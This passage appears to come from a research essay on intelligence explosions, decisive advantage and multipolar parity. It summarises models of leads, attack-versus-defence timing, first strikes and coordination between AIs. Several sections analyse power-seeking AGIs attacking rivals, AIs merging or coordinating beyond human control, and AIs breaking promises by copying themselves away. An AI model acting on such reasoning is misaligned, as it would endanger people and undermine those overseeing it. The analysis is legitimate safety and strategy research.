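Some tasks may also remain with humans. In Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. If AI did 90 per cent of a project's work instantly and humans did the rest at the old pace, one task after another, the project would still take a tenth of the original time, however capable the AI was at its tasks.

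The number of chips might not stay fixed either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated quickly enough, though much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether they will be. Forethought replies more directly to a similar worry about training data, arguing that better software, by definition, gets the same capabilities from less data as well as less computing power.

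### The time each cycle takes

In Davidson and Houlden's equations, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In reality, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

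Ord illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. Their first doubling of chip speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so after four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. But if a cycle can never take less than a month, at most 48 cycles fit into those four years, and the total improvement is finite. Growth could still be very fast. A system whose capability squared every month would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four months, though its capability would always remain finite.

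Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He finds it quite plausible that capability will first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, and that the growth rate will then climb as AI shortens generation times. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until capability levels off near some limit.

A lead stays constant while capability grows at a steady rate, widens while the growth rate is rising, and closes near the ceiling. If a follower stays exactly six months behind on the same path and capability doubles every six months, the leader remains twice as capable as the follower. As the doubling time falls to one month, the leader's advantage grows to 64 times. It then stops growing, and it disappears when the leader levels off and the follower reaches the same limit six months later. The danger comes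 after the lead has widened and before it closes, when the leader has its greatest advantage and may know that it won't last.

Ord also warns that AI-driven research would make a single winner more likely, and that a constant speed-up like Northland's could bring many of the dangers without changing the shape of the growth curve.

It would be hard to tell during such a period how it would end. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, those figures would fit both a curve that reaches infinity and one that never does. Ord shows that no finite series of measurements can settle which curve is right without strong assumptions about what happens later. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Generation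 times are easier to observe, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report them.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that the claim depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that the defences by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers fail to overcome the case for doubt. The claim requires growth to accelerate and then continue for a long time. World population growth also accelerated after 1800, and the resulting increase was impressive but nothing like a singularity.

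Davidson and Houlden's central case, in which the acceleration ends after seven doublings, is largely consistent with this criticism. But a leader doesn't need a singularity, only a large enough lead over one rival for long enough to act, and a tenfold speed-up lasting a year might be enough. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against unlimited growth than against a temporary lead.

Who gets the lead may depend on where the feedback takes place. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. If AI also has to improve and manufacture chips, they expect power to spread across many countries and industries, because AI companies can't do that without suppliers.

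### Two economies and the gaps between them

Followers copy, spy, invest and sometimes give up, so a constant six-month lag is only a convenient assumption. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how the gap changes. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up.

Sytsma divides the difference between a leading and a following economy into four gaps: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have to run it on, and how much other capital they own, such as factories. The technology, deployment and capital gaps together determine the income gap. Leaving aside the leader's initial head start, and as long as there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change like this:

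change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

The two λs are the rates at which each gap would change on its own. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use. All gaps are logarithmic, so when a gap doubles, a twofold advantage becomes fourfold.

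The gaps close if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. Otherwise they widen. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal, and copying alone would shrink each by about 20 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still close, by about 10 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though the follower copies just as fast. Sytsma calls this case a development flywheel. In this model, an intelligence explosion means that λx is positive, so a technology gap widens even without any contribution from deployment.

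A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, since it can't deploy AI that it has no chips to run, but the shortage can end up protecting its lead because a richer economy can buy more chips. The leader then runs more AI, learns from it, improves its technology and becomes richer still. If μ is the strength of the link from income to hardware and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own, this loop widens the lead when β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). With λx and λh both at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the lead widens when β exceeds 0.2.

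Other capital mostly affects the timing of the divergence. Investment responds to higher productivity immediately in half of Sytsma's runs and gradually in the other half. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but can't prevent it.

### How often the lead became decisive

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The other parameters were drawn at random for each run, nearly all from wide ranges. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In the rest, the lead was self-reinforcing, and in about half of all runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years.

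A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it widened the gap in those that did not. A hundredfold gap appeared in 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 contained an intelligence explosion. The loop from income to hardware caused the gap in another 80, and the development flywheel in 2. **An intelligence explosion was therefore sufficient for a DEA but not necessary.** This is Sytsma's most important result for the stability of a multipolar world, because evidence against an explosion would not show that rivals will keep up. An economy could pull ahead through ordinary investment and learning, even while its AI technology was leaking to everyone else.

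The percentages are much less informative, because they depend on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs contained an explosion from the start, and every such run diverges in this model. Of these roughly 2,500 runs, 78 per cent reached the hundredfold gap within 20 years, compared with only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion. About two in five of those 1,500 still diverged, but most did so too slowly to reach the gap in that time. Someone who thought an explosion impossible could use the same model and report a 5 per cent chance of extreme dominance instead of 50.

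The upper limit of 0.50 comes from earlier work by Forethought on how much automation would speed up software progress. Sytsma assumed a fourfold acceleration, counted half of software progress as relevant, and assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by the follower. That quarter corresponds to the engines in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, because the follower doesn't share it. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the limit would be about 0.2. The result therefore depends heavily on this share, which the model can't be used to estimate.

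### What the follower could still do

Sytsma next took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and hampers its efforts to build more capacity. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

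| Follower's policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

During an intelligence explosion, the technology gap keeps widening by itself, so cutting the leader off from chips and markets does little. Where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by only about a year. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Without an explosion, the lead depends on hardware and deployment, which the follower can attack directly. These runs also generally took longer to reach the hundredfold gap than runs with an explosion,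 which averaged about ten years.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, strong denial still worked in 93 per cent of cases after the leader became five times richer, whereas weak denial at the same point worked in only 30 per cent. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

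The follower's power to deny the leader anything is also an assumption. To do so, an economy with a fifth of the leader's income would have to control something the leader can't do without, such as a chip factory or a critical mineral, and the leader would have years to find a substitute.

Sytsma also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so human workers never limit output. Relaxing this assumption changes the speed and size of the divergence but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Sytsma leaves out misuse, alignment failures and loss of control, so the winner can't be an AI. The parameters stay constant for 20 years, so an explosion never hits a ceiling like the one Davidson and Houlden impose. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

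The model also includes only two economies, and neither can form an alliance or start a war. Sytsma says explicitly that a DEA is not military dominance. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear missiles. Whether they would protect it depends on how quickly the rival could use its wealth to develop a way to stop them.

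## Conditions for rough parity: attack time, defence time and lag

A country that has fallen behind can still be safe if it can prepare a defence before the leader finishes preparing an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this race in a paper on the "polarity problem", the question of how likely a single winner is once at least one power-seeking AGI exists. They posted it as a draft for comment, and no later version seems to have appeared. The model describes AI systems attacking each other, but much of its arithmetic also applies to states.

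### The race between attack and defence

The Lag-Attack-Defense model uses four durations. Takeoff time runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it acts on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This is narrower than the usual meaning of takeoff, because it can end well before superintelligence. Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's. Attack time and defence time are how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival unless the rival already has a defence in place, in which case the attack fails.

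The leader starts work on its attack as soon as its takeoff ends, and the follower does the same with its defence. The leader wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

In the earlier example, Northland was six months ahead and needed two years to build and deploy its submarine-tracking sensors. Southland keeps its deterrent if it can develop a countermeasure in less than 18 months. If Northland needed only five months, it would win even if Southland could defend itself instantly, because Southland would still be in takeoff when the attack came. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins however small its lead.

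### What a sudden jump changes

In this model, a one-week takeoff is no more dangerous than a ten-year takeoff if attack time, defence time and lag stay the same. Bostrom had argued otherwise, using the example of a project with a six-month lead over its rival. The project takes nine months to reach the crossover, where the AI itself does most of the work of improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence, so it gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff affects neither the lag nor the time needed for attack or defence.

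Takeoff time cancels out only if both AIs take equally long. If the leader's takeoff lasts 12 months and the follower's lasts 15, the extra three months add to the lag. If the follower can instead copy the leader and finish in eight months, a six-month lag shrinks to two. One reason takeoff times could differ, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, is that the constraints needed to keep an AI aligned with human values may slow it down.

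A jump in capability could also lengthen the lag. If progress comes in unpredictable leaps, the second project may need a long time to make the same leap as the first. Having more projects would help to fill such gaps.

The level of capability a jump produces also matters, because more advanced AIs plan faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one unit. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, attack takes 150 units while the lag and defence together take 126, so the follower survives.

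With an attack time of 150, a defence time of 75 and a lag of 51, the follower needs 126 and survives. If better AI makes both sides three times faster, attack takes 50 and defence takes 25, but with the lag still at 51 the follower needs 76 and the leader wins. Faster planning therefore favours the leader when the lag stays the same, even if it helps both sides equally. If the lag also fell to a third, as it might if both sides shared most of their research, the follower would need only 42 and would survive again. A follower that needs longer to defend than the leader needs to attack loses however much both sides speed up, even with no lag.

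### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest first ranking them by length. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orderings. In the other two, the attack time is longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and defence time add up to more than the attack time. The probabilities below illustrate the view of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time.

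| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Single winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The four cases in which a single winner is certain have a combined probability of 92 per cent, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. Nearly all of that probability comes from assuming that the lag will last months and an attack only days.

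A more specific model gives each duration a normal distribution. If the lag averages 60 days, attack 6 and defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 days, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days, attack 30 and defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the leader has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning. Its attack would finish 12 days too late on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days.

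These results are extreme because the distributions are narrow. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. When the uncertainty is small, the outcome is also very sensitive to the lag. With the original standard deviations, lengthening the average lag from 15 days to 27 gives the leader an even chance, and lengthening it to 33 days gives a 92 per cent chance. An actor that misjudges a rival's progress by a few weeks could therefore be defeated when it expected to be safe.

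### When a leader that could win holds back

The basic model has the leader attack automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let it compare expected values. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of not attacking

Suppose that, for the leader, victory is worth 100, leaving the rival alone is worth 50 and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is better than even. If failure leaves it no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. A leader that is 92 per cent sure of winning is much harder to deter, since a failed attack would have to be worth less than −525.

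A nuclear power could face a penalty that large, because retaliation for a failed attack might destroy its cities. An AI with copies hidden in many countries might lose very little. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest increasing the penalty for failure through trade, so that an AI whose attack failed would lose access to goods it couldn't produce as cheaply itself.

Making peace more attractive also deters attack. If leaving the rival alone were worth 95 instead of 50, the same leader would not attack even if failure were worth only 0. Developers might do this by giving AIs goals that they can largely satisfy without controlling everything, or by making them care much less about the distant future. This requires choosing an AI's goals reliably, and developers who can do that might not need to worry about it attacking at all.

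The follower nearly always prepares a defence, because permanent defeat would be far worse than the effort of defending. If it could attack instead, it would succeed only if its lag and attack time together were shorter than the leader's defence time, and it would risk a strike by the leader in the meantime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting each side choose between attack and defence changes little. In their analysis, the leader still prefers to attack because they rate a failed attack as roughly as good as a successful defence. That rating is reasonable for an AI that need not fear retaliation, but it is wrong for a state whose rival has nuclear missiles.

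### Doubt about who leads, and more than two rivals

An AI may not know whether it is ahead. According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, this favours defence in two ways. An attack is less likely to succeed if the attacker turns out to be the follower, and an AI that may be the follower has more reason to fear an attack and prepare for one.

But fear of attack is a reason to defend only if the defence would be ready in time. Suppose attack takes five months, defence takes two, and one AI is six months ahead, but neither knows which one leads. The leader can strike after five months, while the follower's defence would be ready only after eight. If an AI expects its rival to attack, it should attack too, since it wins if it is ahead and loses whatever it does if it is behind. With a lag of two months, the follower's defence would be ready after four months, so defending could save it. Doubt about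 who leads therefore does most to preserve parity when the lag is already short.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it had a 92 per cent chance of beating each one, and the results were independent, it would have a 66 per cent chance of beating all five rivals in a group of five and a 43 per cent chance of beating all ten in a group of ten. It would also have to divide its resources among several attacks, which would lengthen the attack time, and if it failed, more parties could impose sanctions on it. The results would not be independent if the rivals used the same chips or software, because one flaw could then disable all of them.

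More rivals also mean more potential attackers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this as another reason for each AI to defend itself, though a frightened AI might attack instead. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence from simulated games between language models. Of 65 wars in three-player games, 51 (78.5 per cent) began with more than one player attacking in the same period, compared with 51.9 per cent of wars in the basic two-player game.

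Adding a player would by itself produce most of that difference. If each player attacked independently at the rate that the two-player wars imply, about 79 per cent of three-player wars would have several attackers. However, all three players attacked in 33 of the 65 wars, about half, compared with the third or so expected if they chose independently. The models' decisions to attack seem to have coincided more than chance would explain. These figures cover only games that ended in war, so they do not show whether a third player made war more or less likely.

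### How the balance changes with investment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack will probably be faster than defence, largely because attackers seem to have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that this advantage can reverse as both sides invest more.

Suppose a defender's software has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds and fixes D. As long as neither has found them all, the expected number of flaws the attacker can exploit is

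A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. A leader with twice the follower's resources can expect more usable flaws along the way, but it has none once the follower has found all ten, so at that point the follower doesn't need to match the leader's resources.

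Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in land invasions. An attacker can concentrate its troops where the defensive line is thin, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold the whole front in strength, while the attacker can usefully crowd only so many troops into one place. The advantage shifts from attacker to defender when full protection of a point stops attacks there, the defender has enough resources to protect every point, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

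Missile defence is probably an exception. If one interceptor is fired at each missile and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, on average one missile gets through out of ten, and a hundred out of a thousand. Firing very many interceptors might not help, since they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe were discussing attacks on a warship, but if the same holds for nuclear missiles, it helps to preserve parity. A follower could keep its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, even if the leader built interceptors at the same rate.

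AI makes these effects more important because searching for flaws now takes much less effort. Automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the number of flaws is fixed, while real programmers keep adding new ones, and AI writes code quickly. Defenders will have the advantage in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new code introduces them.

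Another difference is that Garfinkel and Dafoe compare what attack and defence achieve for a given investment, whereas parity in the Lag-Attack-Defense model depends on how long each takes. For example, a software patch can cost almost nothing and still take months to reach every power station that needs it.

Software and missiles may not be the right guide to future weapons. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that an AGI will probably need to strike first because attack will beat defence, intelligence will matter more than material resources, and an attack will need little material to start. According to the post, this argument would fail if those conditions did not hold and takeoff were distributed widely enough that the strongest systems always stayed close in capability. A state with many factories and a somewhat weaker AI has a much better chance if material resources matter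 more than intelligence.

### Attacks that may or may not succeed

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a defence that is one day late is useless, and one that is on time always works. Economists who study conflict usually let the chance of success depend on how much each side commits. One formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention is

leader's chance of success = C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower devote to the conflict, and m is how strongly an advantage affects the result. If the leader has twice as much, its chance is 67 per cent when m is 1 and 94 per cent when m is 4.

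The shape of takeoff matters again under a formula like this, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose C₁ and C₂ stand for capability and m is 1. A six-month lead gives the leader a 67 per cent chance of success if capability doubles every six months. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival and its chance is over 98 per cent. So Bostrom was right about the shape of takeoff if success depends on relative strength, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right if a completed defence works against any attacker. Mathematically proven software might come close to such a defence, though it is hard to think of a military equivalent.

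In a discussion of *The polarity problem draft*, one reader expected more realistic models to favour the leader even more, because the leader could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. For example, it might buy up the follower's suppliers or sabotage the follower's training runs. The lag may also grow while both sides prepare, as it did in most runs of RAND's model of two economies.

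### Bargains, coalitions and mergers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that two rational AIs won't reach a settlement, even though war is costly and there should be one that both prefer to fighting. Each AI has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Anything the follower concedes makes the leader stronger and an attack more tempting. Governments face the same two obstacles. Goldstein expects them to be especially serious between AIs and humans, and adds that humans can't easily interpret what goes on inside an AI and that the two would analyze the same information differently.

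One of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main recommendations is to limit what AIs know about each other's capabilities, because an AI that is less sure of winning is less likely to attack. But among actors that can bargain, such uncertainty is a well-known cause of war, since each side may overestimate its strength and demand too much. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise this tension but remain confident in the proposal. Their confidence seems misplaced unless AIs cannot bargain.

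The model also leaves out coalitions. If a follower could share its completed defence with everyone further behind, they would need much less time to defend themselves. But the two strongest AIs could also end parity by joining forces against the rest, even if neither could have won alone.

AIs might even be able to merge completely. In the 2008 message *trade or merge?*, Dai likened two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce their agreements, while a merged company can struggle to get managers and employees to serve the owners' interests. Dai thought a merger might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue their combined goals. They could agree on its design, build it where both could inspect it, and hand over their resources gradually, so that neither could gain much by cheating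 at any stage. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai judged it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than humans can.

The reader of the polarity draft raised the same possibility as an objection to the model. AIs that could make unbreakable agreements would in effect turn a multipolar world into a unipolar one without a war. The combined AI would pursue a compromise between their goals, weighted by the power each had when they made the agreement. It would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because a single agency would make the highest-level decisions.

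*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* raises doubts about all this. AIs may have no explicit list of goals to merge, and they might learn as little from reading each other's code as humans would from each other's brain scans. An AI that can copy itself might also find it easier than a human to break a promise and disappear. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes cases where AIs negotiate over the written specification for a successor they train together. This would avoid some of these problems because no one would have to extract and merge the AIs' goals, but the AIs would still need interpretability tools good enough to check that the successor had turned out as agreed.

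AIs will probably get better at making agreements gradually, and parity might survive the early stages. AIs that could verify only simple promises might agree not to attack each other well before they trusted each other enough to merge. Parity is in more danger later, when a group of AIs can commit to a common plan and exclude everyone else.

### Whether many AIs are safer than one

Even if parity is possible, it may not be desirable. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. This favours many AIs over one only if there are enough of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that no AI shares human values is 35 per cent with ten AIs, and falls below 1 per cent only with more than 40. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humanity might keep some influence even if most AIs were hostile, as small countries do when they join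 alliances.

But the chances may not be independent, and the reader of *The polarity problem draft* thought that a world with exactly one friendly AI in ten was unlikely. If the AIs differed because some developers were more careless than others, the careless ones would not adopt the recommended safeguards either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves point out that varied AIs are harder for one attacker to defeat, but also harder for humans to align by a single method.

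*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) points out that many AIs could permanently disempower humanity just as one could. Carlsmith also expects people to have much better tools by then, including other AI systems, for detecting and restraining misbehaving AI. This would help humans in a multipolar world, provided those systems remain on their side.

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that a single centre of power could lock in one group's values, stagnate, attract ruthless people who want to control it, and fail everywhere at once. Duettmann adds that it would have fewer independent people testing its AI for deception, and that a bid for sole control could provoke a catastrophic strike, since other states already have weapons that can destroy civilisation. The danger of such a strike,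 however, would disappear once a single power was secure.

Duettmann's post lists the spread of dangerous technology, repeated takeover attempts and coordination failures among the risks of multipolar worlds, and proposes ways to reduce them. One is to build advanced AI as many specialised services instead of one general agent. Another is to design computer systems so that each component has access only to what it needs, which limits the damage when an attacker breaks into one component. AI assistants could also negotiate agreements on people's behalf and make those agreements easier to enforce, although better enforcement would also let AIs merge.

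The main reason to doubt that many AIs are safer than one is persistent conflict, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if the risk of it were high enough, a single gamble on one AI would be preferable. Suppose a single winner has a ten per cent chance of being safe. A multipolar world with a 2.3 per cent risk of catastrophic war every year would have about the same chance of surviving a century. Over a thousand years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.23 per cent for the multipolar world to do better. Parity is therefore attractive in the long term only if the risk of war is very low or falls over time.

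That risk depends on how parity is maintained. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and smaller. So parity maintained by easy defence is much safer for bystanders than parity maintained by an arms race, and humans would be bystanders in a war between AIs.

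### What parity requires

If the follower's lag is short enough, it can survive whatever the leader wants. Otherwise, parity lasts only as long as the leader chooses not to attack. Rough parity is more likely to last the more of these conditions hold:

1. Defence takes less time than attack. For software, researchers can compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long it takes for most machines to receive the patch. For physical weapons, they can compare the time needed to deploy a weapon with the time needed to deploy a countermeasure.
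2. The lag is shorter than the difference between attack time and defence time. Researchers can measure how many months followers take to match the leader's best system, including systems that it uses only internally.
3. The follower's takeoff is at least as fast as the leader's. The time between successive generations of AI at each laboratory is a reasonable proxy.
4. Defenders can protect nearly every weak point. A useful measure is the share of serious software flaws that defenders find and fix before anyone exploits them.
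5. A failed attack would cost the leader a great deal. Analysts can estimate how many of a rival's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, and how much of the leader's supply of chips, energy and minerals comes from rivals.
6. Several rivals are close behind and have different weaknesses. This requires counting the rivals whose lag is shorter than the attack time, and checking how much of their hardware and software they have in common.
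7. The leader is unsure that it leads, and the lag is short. Analysts could compare the margin of error in rivals' estimates of each other's capabilities with the actual lag. If the rivals can bargain, this uncertainty may do more harm than good.
8. No bloc can outmatch everyone else. The relevant quantity is the largest share of the world's AI computing power controlled by systems or states that can make binding agreements with each other.

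## Game theory: the incentives to race and to strike first

A leader that could defeat its rival may still prefer a settlement. Suppose Northland has a 60 per cent chance of taking some territory from Southland by force, and each side would suffer losses worth a tenth of the territory's value if they fought. Any division that gives Northland between 50 and 70 per cent of the territory would then leave both better off than war.

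In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon attributed the failure to agree on such a division partly to private information about strength and partly to the commitment problem, in which a rising actor cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

### Why a future shift in power can cause a war now

In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Robert Powell found in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the risk of war depends on how far power shifts in one step, compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

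A two-period example shows why. In each period there is a prize worth 1 to divide. The declining side would win a war now with probability p₁ and a war later with probability p₂, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. War costs the declining side c, and the later period counts d times as much as the present one. Attacking now is worth p₁(1 + d) − c. If there is peace, the most the rising side can hand over today is the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow it will concede only what the declining side could get by fighting then, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if that is negative. So the declining side attacks if

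p₁(1 + d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p₂ − c)

| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Weight on later period | Value of attacking | Value of peace | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Yes |

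In the top row, the rising side could prevent the war by giving up all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. It would be better off doing so, because it would keep 0.4 and could expect only 0.3 from fighting now, assuming the same losses from war. But nobody could force it to give up tomorrow's share when the time came. When the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, today's prize is enough compensation. This is why a sudden jump in AI capability is more dangerous than a gradual shift of the same size, which would leave time to compensate the declining side in small steps.

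A cost of war of 1 represents nuclear retaliation. It deters the attack in both cases where the two periods count equally, but not if the later period counts three times as much. A government that expected its rival to become a permanent singleton would put great weight on the future, and the cost of war would then have to exceed 2.2 to deter it. The formula probably exaggerates how much a nuclear power stands to lose, though, because it assumes the rising side can take everything as soon as the other side's threat to fight is no longer worth carrying out. In practice, making such demands of a nuclear power is also risky.

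Which side is losing relative power can change during a takeoff. In Ord's account, a lead widens while growth is accelerating and shrinks as capability approaches a ceiling. The follower therefore has the stronger motive for a preventive strike at the beginning, and the leader has it near the end.

A follower could try to stop the leader without an invasion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that a nuclear-armed rival might fear a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories less than it fears an American superintelligence. They see three ways for a state to build superintelligence without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be little reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, which is hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win the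 race themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Fear of being attacked first can lead to a pre-emptive attack even without a shift in power. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

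Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking an unprepared rival is worth 0.8, a war that both start is worth 0.4, and falling victim to a surprise attack is worth 0. Neither side wants to attack if it is confident that the other won't, but striking first becomes the better choice once a side puts the chance of being attacked above one in three. If each side has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, suffering a surprise attack might be worth 0.3 instead of 0. That would raise the threshold to two in three, even before allowing for the damage that retaliation would do to the attacker.

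AI could again lower the threshold for a first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better intelligence analysis might reveal where missiles and submarines are, and that merely believing a rival can find them might undermine deterrence. Leaders would also have less time to call each other and check whether an alarm was false before deciding how to respond.

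Hardened silos and quieter submarines reduce the fear of surprise attack, but they do much less to remove the motive for a preventive strike if both sides expect AI to defeat those defences in two years.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

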